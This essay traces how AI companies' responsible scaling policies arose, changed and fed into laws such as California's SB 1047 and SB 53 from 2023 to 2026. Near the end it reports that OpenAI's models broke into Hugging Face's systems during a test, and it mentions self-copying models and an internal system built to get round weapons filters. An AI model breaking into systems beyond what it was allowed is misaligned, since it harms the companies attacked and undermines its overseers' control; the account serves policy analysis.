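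The same speaker also worried about the people who might otherwise campaign for laws. Most people working on AI safety already worked for companies building advanced AI, and soon so many careers and reputations might depend on getting along with these companies that no one would object. Anthropic had put off writing some of its most important promises, those covering models at ASL-4. The speaker feared a future in which the policy "caused a bunch of people to get off of Anthropic's back" and Anthropic never wrote those promises.

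In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, companies forestall a law by giving the public enough that campaigning for it is no longer worthwhile. The speaker described a process that requires fewer concessions from companies, in which a campaign becomes harder to mount because the people most likely to organise it now work for the companies or support them. This can happen without anyone intending it, since a researcher who joins Anthropic to work on its safeguards may sincerely think that is the best use of their time.

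The more optimistic speaker in the dialogue also estimated a 60% or so chance that Anthropic would publish tests and reasonably specific safeguards for ASL-4 within two years, provided that no model reached ASL-3 before then. The critic roughly agreed. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, within the two years, when most of the ASL-4 safeguards were still unwritten.

METR, in its edit, and Amodei, in his "prototype" remark, replied that voluntary policies were insufficient but did not compete with laws. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, went further and argued that those who wanted a pause in AI development had no coherent policy. He thought good scaling policies were a necessary first step and had the advantage of being a concrete proposal. His challenge was fair to people who merely wanted AI to stop, but not to Wasil, who had named several measures a government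 could take.

### What the authors remembered in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. The change led several of those involved to explain what they had originally wanted. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop and pitch the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the work on the new version.

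Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled three goals for the policies. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, because a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had set itself. He wanted a testbed for practices that could inform government policy. He also hoped for more agreement about which dangers were real and what would reduce them. He asked readers to take this as his own thinking rather than METR's.

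Karnofsky also said he had hoped the testbed would give legislators a "floor" to build on if the political will to reduce AI risk turned out to be strong. If it turned out to be weak, he thought the companies' voluntary practices might be the best that anyone could get. This is a sensible hedge for someone who fears a catastrophe, since it provides some protection either way. It would also suit a company, which would either supply the first draft of a strong law or face only its own rules.

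This reasoning is weak because it treats political will as something companies cannot influence, when the critics' complaint was that voluntary policies would affect it. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post, one reader made the related point that the heads of leading AI companies help create or destroy political will by what they say in public.

Karnofsky noted that the policies appeared when the prospects for aggressive regulation were near their peak. Famous scientists had recently begun to warn of catastrophe, and the British summit and an American executive order on AI soon followed. That timing makes his hope for a floor easier to understand, and it also fits the forestalling account.

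By 2026 he had changed his mind about how the testbed could work. He had once hoped that governments would be more likely to create an ambitious safety regime if companies agreed that one was needed. Now he put more hope in companies doing useful things that didn't slow them down, which laws could later require of everyone. He had found that policymakers cared a great deal about whether a safety measure would hold the industry back. But if a law can only require what companies already do without much trouble, their practice becomes the law's upper limit as well as its floor.

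Anthropic gave its own account of what it had hoped for, under the name "theory of change", which means an explanation of how an action is supposed to bring about a result. It had four parts:

1. The policy would force Anthropic itself to treat safeguards as a condition of training and launching models.
2. Other companies would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or inform laws.
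3. When a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic would add safeguards and use the evidence to urge other companies and governments to act.
4. By the time models needed safeguards that no company could provide alone, governments would see the danger and help.

Three of the four parts therefore involved governments, and the last relied on them completely. Anthropic judged that the policy had improved its own safeguards and influenced other companies and some early laws. But the plan to persuade governments to act when models reached the thresholds had mostly failed, because the test results were unclear. Anthropic could no longer show that the biological risk from its models was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either, and it recognised that this was a weak case for asking everyone else to act.

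These recollections only partly match the statements of 2023. At the summit, Amodei had spoken of a race to the top and of governments using the policies, so Anthropic didn't invent those aims afterwards. But he hadn't presented the thresholds as occasions for lobbying. Karnofsky wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal and that he had always expected policies to reduce risk mainly through government action. METR's exception for dangerous rivals supports his account. But METR had also tried to win over people who wanted a moratorium by arguing that development should halt once dangerous capabilities appeared. A reader in 2023 could easily have taken the halt as the main point and the exception as a minor qualification.

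### Whose prediction held

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, thought events had proved the critics right. In a response to Karnofsky's post, he wrote that people worried about AI had faced a choice in 2023. They could tell policymakers that progress was already too fast and ask for immediate limits, as he had wanted, or they could ask companies and governments to promise to act if certain dangers appeared. He estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and money had gone into the second approach. He thought it had achieved very little, because there were still no clear tests for when the promises applied and nobody was keeping them. He wanted advocates to push instead for measures that would take effect at once, such as legal liability for developers or a halt to building data centres.

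Karnofsky agreed that political will had fallen well short of his hopes and that some of the project's founding aims now looked untenable. But he thought the record was even worse for people who had demanded an immediate pause. He had seen almost no appetite for laws meant to slow AI down immediately, and more for laws based on testing. Habryka replied that he had never expected a sudden pause, and that the effort spent on scaling policies should be compared with that spent on direct regulation. Karnofsky called this a "much muddier comparison".

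Others conceded more. Hubinger said that the case for scaling policies had always depended heavily on their becoming regulation. He now considered that extremely unlikely and said people should therefore have less confidence in the policies. Another participant told Habryka that his view of the policies had "aged better than mine", but disagreed with other parts of what he had written.

The critics were right about the promise to pause, at least in Anthropic's case. Wasil had expected a company to break its policy under pressure from a competitor. Anthropic revised its policy before it reached that point, and blamed ambiguous tests, an anti-regulatory climate and requirements it couldn't meet alone. The difference is small for someone who had counted on the promise. Habryka himself thought Anthropic had been right to abandon it. In a comment quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy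 v3*, he called the old policy "obviously unworkable", but added that people who break promises should still answer for it.

The policies' authors can claim some success in influencing the law. Anthropic and Karnofsky both point to new laws that require developers to publish a policy of this general kind. But Karnofsky admits he has seen nothing close to a law that requires specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

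Nobody has shown that scaling policies drew support away from stronger laws. For that to have happened, there must have been people who would otherwise have campaigned for those laws, and legislators who would have listened to them. The participants disagreed about the people. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, said that only two or three of its current staff had come from full-time technical work on AI safety. Another participant replied with a list of more than a dozen who had been involved in the field for years, many of them in jobs that Barnes didn't count as technical. American politics also turned towards growth and competition with other countries, for reasons that had little to do with scaling policies, so legislators might have rejected stricter proposals however many people had campaigned for them.

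### How much the statements prove

METR and Anthropic openly wanted to shape regulation, as their statements from 2023 show. METR published its hopes for a testbed, and Amodei his for a prototype, before anyone could know whether laws would follow, so these aims were not made up in hindsight. A critic who presents Anthropic's wish to influence the law as a hidden motive is wrong to call it hidden.

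The recollections of 2026 deserve less trust. Anthropic published its account while withdrawing a promise, and it had reason to emphasise purposes the policy had already served. Karnofsky was defending a revision he had led, and one reader complained that hardly anyone had mentioned the fortune he stood to gain through his wife when Anthropic went public. People also misremember without meaning to mislead. Barnes believed METR's broad aims had stayed constant, but said she wouldn't be surprised to learn that she had once emphasised conditional commitments more. On the other hand, Karnofsky admitted that he had been part of the approach to setting goals that he now rejected, and he agreed that "We can't leave this up to the companies", which is an inconvenient thing for an AI company's employee to publish.

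METR and Anthropic could also want different things while using nearly the same words. METR sold no AI models, so a law much stricter than the companies' policies would have placed little burden on it. It also stood to benefit from laws that require testing, because they create work and influence for organisations that test. Anthropic would have to obey whatever law resulted. METR could therefore write that outsiders would probably demand more than companies had offered without conceding anything itself, while the same statement from Anthropic would have been a substantial concession.

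A company can want to shape the law and also to prevent some versions of it. It might want a mild law partly because that would make a strict one less likely. Amodei's statement that scaling policies were no substitute for regulation has some value, because legislators could quote it back at Anthropic if the company ever argued otherwise. But he named no bill, threshold or penalty at the summit. The "well-crafted testing and auditing regimes" he hoped for could have meant an annual report to an agency, or a licence that the agency could refuse.

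## Did the policies strengthen and weaken with the threat of regulation?

In 2023 several governments seemed likely to regulate advanced AI, but by early 2025 the American government had turned against doing so. If companies wrote scaling policies to forestall regulation, we would expect them to have adopted the policies when regulation seemed likely and weakened them once the American government changed its position. The companies did publish their policies when governments were paying attention. Their later conduct fits this explanation less well, because they loosened some commitments and tightened others, and the largest retreat came more than a year after the American change.

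### The order of adoption

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies. These covered testing models before release and protecting model weights, but not writing scaling policies. The British government went further before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, asking leading companies to publish their safety policies, including their practices on "responsible capability scaling". It released their replies on 27 October. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the week before the Paris summit or on its opening day, and Google DeepMind published a second version of its own.

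| Policy | Date | Government event | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first version | 19 September 2023 | White House commitments, 21 July 2023 | 60 days after |
| | | Britain releases companies' replies, 27 October 2023 | 38 days before |
| OpenAI, first version | 18 December 2023 | Bletchley summit opens, 1 November 2023 | 47 days after |
| Google DeepMind, first version | 17 May 2024 | Seoul summit opens, 21 May 2024 | 4 days before |
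| Meta, first version | 3 February 2025 | Paris summit opens, 10 February 2025 | 7 days before |
| Google DeepMind, second version | 4 February 2025 | Paris summit | 6 days before |
| Microsoft, first version | 8 February 2025 | Paris summit | 2 days before |
| Amazon, first version | 10 February 2025 | Paris summit | same day |

Anthropic published its scaling policy before any government had set a deadline for one. Amodei said that he and a co-founder had spent months on it, so the work probably began before Britain asked any company for a policy. Politics could still have influenced it, since Anthropic knew that a summit was coming and had just made promises at the White House.

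OpenAI published its policy after the British request, but almost seven weeks after the Bletchley summit. If it had mainly wanted to impress the ministers there, it would have had good reason to finish sooner. Google DeepMind's publication date looks much more like a response to a deadline, and the companies that published around the Paris summit had a deadline to meet.

This order fits the economics of self-regulation, since a wish to forestall regulation explains a late adopter better than the first one. But when most of the late adopters published, there was much less regulation to forestall in the United States. Donald Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and his vice-president used the Paris summit to warn against excessive regulation. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon still published. They had publicly promised to do so by a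 set date, and breaking that promise would have been embarrassing at a summit full of officials from countries that still cared about such commitments. European law was also on its way. A wish for good standing with governments explains the companies' timing better than fear of an American statute does, although a short document takes so little work that even a weak motive could have been enough.

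### A revision sixteen days after a veto

A governor's veto is a better test than a summit, because it makes a law less likely without changing what any model can do. On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and follow them. The second version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 15 October.

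Several of Anthropic's changes made its policy easier to comply with. The company gave itself six months rather than three between full rounds of testing, and replaced a fixed safety margin between tested models and the next threshold with informal estimates. A model that could copy itself and keep itself running would now trigger more tests and faster preparation, rather than the stronger safeguards required under the 2023 policy. Anthropic also withdrew a promise to protect its existing models against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers.

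Other changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research. It had previously relied on tests chosen in advance, but now it had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. It also promised written reports on capabilities and safeguards, with comments from outside experts.

Anthropic attributed the revision to a year's experience. It admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It concluded that it needed more flexibility and a better way to track its own compliance. This explanation is believable, because a rewrite on this scale is very unlikely to have begun after the veto, and a company loosening its policy because the bill had failed would have had no reason to add a threshold. The dates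 are still consistent with Anthropic having held back the finished text until the bill was settled.

### If a rival carries on

The second version also made it easier for Anthropic to lower its safeguards because of a competitor. Since 2023, the companies' policies have become steadily more permissive about what a company may do if it has promised to stop but its rivals continue.

METR's exception for dangerous rivals was a last resort that also served as a warning, because a company using it had to declare an immediate danger of catastrophe and admit that its own models were part of that danger. Karnofsky later thought this wording was based on overestimates of how much tests could reveal about danger and how willing policymakers were to assume AI was dangerous until proven safe.

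Anthropic's exception was even narrower at first. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the company reserved it in 2023 for an "extreme emergency", such as "a clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any developer that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, so an ordinary competitor with weaker rules could qualify. Anthropic would still have had to make a serious effort to persuade the American government to act.

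The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's policy set no trigger. The company noted that its measures would protect society only if other developers took similar ones, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did.

OpenAI added its clause two months later, on 15 April, when *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the first full revision since the 2023 beta. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions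 of dollars.

Suppose a competitor releases a model that gives real help with a biological weapon, with only a weak filter. Under METR's terms, a company that wanted to release a similar model would have to tell the authorities that doing so was unsafe. Under OpenAI's terms, the company could say that the dangerous help was already available and that a model with a slightly better filter added little. That argument may be correct. But each company in turn can use it, and after several have, there could be many more ways to get the help than when the first company used it. OpenAI's public acknowledgement is the main protection against this, since outsiders would at least know it was happening.

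The clauses by Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeared within three months of Trump's inauguration, which fits the forestalling account. Anthropic's wider exception, however, came before the election. The early 2025 clauses could also be a response to the Chinese company DeepSeek, a specific example of the less careful competitor that companies had previously worried about only in the abstract. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of the inauguration. Anyone could download it, and it came close to OpenAI's best on mathematics and programming.

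### Looser and tighter in 2025

In its April revision, OpenAI also replaced its four risk levels with two, High and Critical, and could now release a High model if its safeguards were good enough. It stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under the framework. But the framework kept some very demanding terms at the Critical level. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI's rules require safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model, and call for a halt to further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

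Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI on persuasion, although both companies faced the same American politics. In September 2025 it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and it extended its safety reviews to some models that only its own staff would use. OpenAI later had to address the subject again because of the law, and it includes "harmful manipulation" among the risks in the separate framework it wrote for California and the EU.

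Anthropic revised its policy twice that spring. In March it added a threshold for models that could help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, and split its threshold for AI research into two levels. It also formally dropped its promise to define tests for each safety level before reaching the one below, saying that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. In May it narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing a model's weights. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the revision extended this to all sophisticated insiders.

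Anthropic justified the May change by arguing that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model in any case. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it at any time since 2023. It changed the standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, the first model to need it.

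No election or bill explains that date. The commitment had existed for more than a year and a half, and Anthropic trimmed it in the week before it would have taken effect. Within days, the company also activated ASL-3, the most demanding step any scaling policy had yet required of it. This came four months after federal officials had lost interest in regulating AI, so a company that wanted only to forestall an American law had no need to do it.

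### What Anthropic gave up in February 2026

Anthropic had previously called its policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, 400 days after the inauguration, removed that language and divided the policy in two. One part sets out what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do. The other sets out what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do to keep the risk of catastrophe reliably low. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

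The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations to the industry is small for present models but very wide for future ones. Anthropic will keep up its ASL-3 protections against amateurs seeking known types of weapon, and expects that to satisfy its recommendation. For a model that could do the work of a top research team, it recommends security strong enough to resist the most capable states and internal controls that even a company's chief executive couldn't get around. Its own plan at that level consists of research projects on security, central records of all its critical AI development, tests of its models' behaviour, and published reports on its progress.

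The previous policy promised strong protection by default but let Anthropic weaken it if a rival didn't match it. Williams and Freund point out that the company now starts from a lower level of protection and exceeds it only if other developers do, or if it has a clear lead. For instance, Anthropic will delay development if it has a model of the most capable kind and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will keep delaying until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every developer with such a model can show strong safety measures and Anthropic can't yet match them.

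These are real commitments to pause, but they apply only in unlikely circumstances. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons probably related to automated research. Anthropic also concedes that it often won't know whether the conditions hold. It will rarely know what its rivals have built but not announced, and it doesn't have to slow down if it can't be sure it is ahead.

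In exchange, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months on its models, including some that it uses only internally, explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also keep a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and grade its own progress. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably as they studied these additions. They still observed that Anthropic would largely be assessing itself, since an outsider must review a report only if it both covers a highly capable model and has had important information removed by Anthropic.

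### The reasons for version 3.0

Anthropic's three reasons included the ambiguity of its thresholds and an "anti-regulatory political climate" in which governments prioritized growth and competition. Slower studies in real laboratories hadn't resolved the ambiguity, because more powerful models appeared before the results did.

The third was that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic quoted a report by the research institute RAND, which describes its top level of security as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have gone against the purpose of the policy.

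The company also argued that a pause could do harm. If careful developers stopped while others continued, it said, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was withdrawing the promise before anything had forced it to. Some readers will see this as candour and others as giving up early.

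Karnofsky put much less weight on politics. He was mainly concerned with design flaws in the old policy, and he thought unilateral promises to pause had never been a good idea. He wrote that neither a high level of present danger nor a sudden realisation that regulation was unlikely had prompted the change. He had known for some time that the prospects for strong laws were poor.

Karnofsky thought the worst of these flaws was the effect on Anthropic's own judgement. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would cross one of the higher thresholds within two years. Declaring that it had would have committed Anthropic to a pause that might last for years and that, he thought, would do the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short of the thresholds, though he didn't believe that Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls. This means that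 a stricter penalty for finding danger makes it harder to trust the company looking for it.

His account is compatible with Anthropic's, because someone can treat a hostile political climate as a given and design a policy around it without any recent political event having prompted the work. But he also said that he first tried to change the policy in February 2025, and that the process was long and laborious. The 400 days between the inauguration and version 3.0 therefore overstate the delay, since he began pushing for the change within weeks of the inauguration. However, he had joined the company full-time only that January, with the policy as his main job, so he would probably have started then whoever was president.

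The threat of regulation had fallen in Washington by February 2026, but California, New York and the EU had all moved to require large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. None of them required a company to pause when its safeguards fell behind, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to do so while expanding the kind of publication that several laws required. Williams and Freund note that the contents of its Risk Reports look broadly consistent with reports that California and the EU already expected from companies. The new duties may therefore have burdened Anthropic less than they seem to.

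### Refusing to act alone

If a company loosens its promises when the prospect of a law disappears, we can't tell from that alone whether it was sincere or only wanted to forestall the law, because either kind of company would do so. A sincere company might gladly accept strict rules that applied to everyone but decline to follow them by itself, since it would lose its place at the front of the industry and the danger would be just as great.

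The two explanations should make different predictions about burdensome safeguards that make sense whatever competitors do. A company that had stopped worrying about legislators could save computing power and annoy fewer customers by filtering less. Anthropic has kept its ASL-3 protections, and Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 lowered none of its existing safeguards. This is only weak evidence in Anthropic's favour, because the company also described the costs as reasonable, and visibly weakening protections against bioweapons would have brought terrible publicity.

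They should also differ over outside scrutiny. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, the power to demand an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July, version 3.4 required the company to disclose whenever it removed material from a public report, which it had already done in its previous report. The same version allowed Anthropic to limit the complete reports to as few as 200 employees, where previously all staff with ordinary clearance could read them, because some of the contents had become too sensitive. Anthropic also decided then that its threshold for automated research would not be met if AI progress held steady only because AI tools were making up for a slowdown elsewhere. External review becomes compulsory once this threshold is met, so the change may delay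 it.

Anthropic has met at least one ambitious goal that it was not bound to meet. In February 2026 it set out to build an internal system that could find ways round its weapons filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined, and was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October, after comparing the system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic judged its own success, but its pursuit of the goal is hard to explain if fear of legislators was the only motive for its safety work.

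A company that says it can't act alone has a powerful reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone, and that reason gets stronger as the danger grows. Williams and Freund drew this conclusion in March 2026 and judged that Anthropic had done less to promote regulation than its own reasoning called for, though they acknowledged that the politics were difficult. They also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases a model above a certain level of ability. These promises would have put little burden on Anthropic, so their absence is weak evidence against the idea that competition alone explains what it gave up.

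Williams and Freund nevertheless preferred version 3.0, in which Anthropic admitted that it wouldn't pause and explained why, to the alternatives. They had never thought it likely that Anthropic would keep its promise and pause. If it had kept the promise and used its exception when the time came, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little to the danger. They worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, would weaken their commitments in the same way without publishing similar reports.

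On this evidence, refusal to act alone explains version 3.0 better than forestalling does. But the dates fit a simpler explanation better than either, which is that companies loosened their commitments as these became harder to keep. Anthropic excluded insiders from its security standard in the week before the standard applied, and gave up its promise to pause when its leaders could foresee having to keep it. In the economists' terms, the cost of the policy was rising while the chance of a law was falling. Sincere and cynical companies would both notice the rising cost, so this pattern doesn't reveal their original motives. It does suggest that the threshold a company is approaching is a better guide to its next revision than events in Congress.

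### The return of pressure in 2026

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At about the same time, OpenAI found signs that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Politicians and journalists became interested in AI companies again. If the policies follow the threat of regulation, they should have become stricter again.

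In practice, OpenAI's safeguards certainly did strengthen. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cited both events as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. OpenAI paused some of its training while it made these changes. By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described training frontier models without live internet access, requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour as training went on, and requiring a passed safety review before each new stage. OpenAI accepted that these requirements slowed its releases.

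The written policies changed much less. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated back to 2023. On 27 October, eight weeks after OpenAI designated Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level, Help Net Security was still citing the April 2025 version as the one that defined that level. Anthropic amended its policy four times between April and July, the last time a few days before the Hugging Face attack, but none of these versions restored an unconditional duty to pause. In April it clarified that it could pause whenever it thought fit, which had already been true.

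OpenAI denied that it was only reacting to the breach and described the new measures as part of a wider tightening as its models grew more capable, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The framework supports this to some extent, because OpenAI had promised since 2025 to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards. But a model that attacks a real company alarms both engineers and senators, so it's impossible to tell from the events of summer 2026 whether OpenAI acted out of fear of the technology or fear of regulation. The events of autumn 2023 are ambiguous for the same reason.

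Anthropic's next step is more informative, because the company said that no safety or security incident had prompted it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that on 30 November Amodei announced, without waiting for competitors to agree, that the company would put off training its next model by six weeks and wait 14 days before using newly trained models for AI research. OpenAI had also paused in September, at what it called a competitive cost. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company now wanted common standards so that careful developers wouldn't be at a disadvantage. Both companies could evidently slow down by themselves for some weeks, so acting alone is possible to a degree. This doesn't refute Anthropic's case for version 3.0, which was about pauses that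 might last for years.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also set out principles for legislation, and presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as "first steps" towards following them. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei's proposal would let regulators block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if they found the risk unacceptable. That goes well beyond what any existing law required, and addresses part of Williams and Freund's complaint. He made the proposal when staying silent was politically riskier than it had been for three years. He said only that Anthropic hoped to formalise its own steps "over time", so for the moment the company could abandon them without revising its policy.

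## How much company language entered government texts?

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is the clearest case of company practice entering a statute. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the Act in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In its findings, the legislature declared that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the use and publication of safety frameworks "as an industry best practice". The Act requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework. But it doesn't require them to stop when their safeguards fall short, as Anthropic had promised to do in 2023. Sixteen companies had made a similar promise in 2024.

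### A proposal older than the policies

Company staff helped write proposals for regulation before any company had a scaling policy. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published the first one, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) called for government oversight of "frontier AI", meaning highly capable models that could threaten public safety. It proposed that developers test models for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine them, and use the results to decide on release. The options ranged from releasing a model without restriction to "not deploying it at all". Developers would reassess a released model if it showed unexpected abilities.

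This list already contains most of a scaling policy. In an outline published that September, METR went further on one point by asking developers to state when they would stop making their models more capable.

Seven of the paper's 24 authors, including three of the six lead authors, listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Nobody from Anthropic was an author, but the acknowledgements thank Jack Clark, one of its co-founders. They also thank Holden Karnofsky, who later helped METR with its outline, and Allan Dafoe, who later co-wrote Google DeepMind's announcement of its framework. The people who later worked on scaling policies had therefore read a plan for regulating their industry, and some had commented on it.

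Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation "unlikely to provide sufficient protection". They considered an authority with the power to punish companies, and licences for releasing models and perhaps for developing them. According to a note, being listed as an author didn't imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an employer, so OpenAI as a company had not asked for licences in this paper. But some of its staff put their names to a proposal much stricter than anything California later passed.

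The word "frontier" spread further than the licences did, appearing in the British, Korean and Californian texts that followed, though with different meanings. Anderljung and colleagues defined a frontier model by the danger it might pose, but conceded that this was too imprecise for a regulator. They suggested starting with models trained with a very large amount of computing power. California did this in SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

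### Britain's "responsible capability scaling"

On 27 October 2023, the British government published a list of nine kinds of safety practice for frontier AI companies. According to the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), leading companies had already committed to six of them in July 2023. The first on the list, "responsible capability scaling", was not one of the six. It closely resembles the outline that METR had published a month earlier.

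METR wanted a developer to name the "specific observations" that would show its model was too dangerous, and the British paper recommended "specific, testable observations". METR asked whether the developer was "prepared to pause", and the paper listed "being prepared to pause" among the practices. The closest match, though a small one, is the phrase "executed as intended". METR used it when asking how a company would ensure that its commitments were followed, and the British officials used it when saying they wanted outsiders to have more confidence in how companies carried out their scaling policies.

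The acknowledgements make it less likely that the three shared words are a coincidence. The UK Government thanked the Alignment Research Center, to which METR then belonged, for contributions that could include commenting on drafts or suggesting practices. It also thanked GovAI, where four of *Frontier AI Regulation*'s authors worked. Officials engaged with companies while writing the government's paper and showed it to them before publication, but the paper doesn't record whether any company asked for changes. It cites *Frontier AI Regulation* only in a footnote about the effects of training data, and that citation isn't evidence that the thresholds came from there.

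The officials also added measures that suited a government. They suggested that companies tell the authorities when a model reached a threshold and which safeguards they proposed, then tell them again before release. They also wanted companies to consult outsiders, including governments, when setting thresholds. One suggested criterion was to reduce risk until it was "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard used in British health and safety law. Companies would first release models in small or reversible ways, and their boards might approve the scaling policy.

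None of this was compulsory. The government described the paper as a "potential menu" and wrote that companies were best placed to judge which practices applied to them. The accompanying press release, the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023), called responsible capability scaling something that several companies were "already putting into action". Anthropic was the only one of the three leading companies that had published a scaling policy by then, so officials were describing the idea as industry practice when it was still mostly a proposal.

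### The promise at Seoul

The commitments that sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 took their definition of frontier AI almost word for word from the British paper, as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in" the most advanced ones. Britain co-hosted the summit, so in this case a government was reusing its own text.

The wording on stopping became stronger. In 2023 the British paper suggested that companies prepare to pause. In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promise to set thresholds at which a risk would be "deemed intolerable". In the extreme, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep the risk below those thresholds. Companies from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East had now agreed to the core of METR's idea.

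They had also agreed to it on terms that left them wide discretion. Each company would set its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors" that included its home government "as appropriate", and would judge for itself whether its safeguards were good enough. It had to explain "how, if at all", outsiders would take part in assessing its models and its framework. Companies could also change their approach later if they published their reasons.

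OpenAI evidently recognised its own practice in the commitments. In the UK Government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, said they would promote wider use of practices "like the Preparedness Framework". The agreement required little new work from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had already published frameworks, but it obliged their competitors to write one. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, said in the same press release that the commitments would help lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation".

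### A standard the companies didn't write

California's legislature tried to turn such promises into law three months later. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, called the bill a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

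The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to have a "safety and security protocol" before training a very large model. The protocol would have had to include tests for dangerous abilities and describe when the developer would shut the model down, and the developer would have had to publish a copy with sensitive parts removed. The protocol was similar enough to Anthropic's policy that someone who had worked on that policy would have known roughly how to write one.

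But the bill would have held companies to a standard that they hadn't written. It prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A developer could have followed its own protocol and still broken the law if the protocol was too weak. The protocol also had to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. This would have addressed the complaint that companies' thresholds relied on vague words like "substantial".

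The bill also called for annual outside audits from 2026 and allowed the state's Attorney General to sue. A Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations updating the definition of covered models. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) adds that developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

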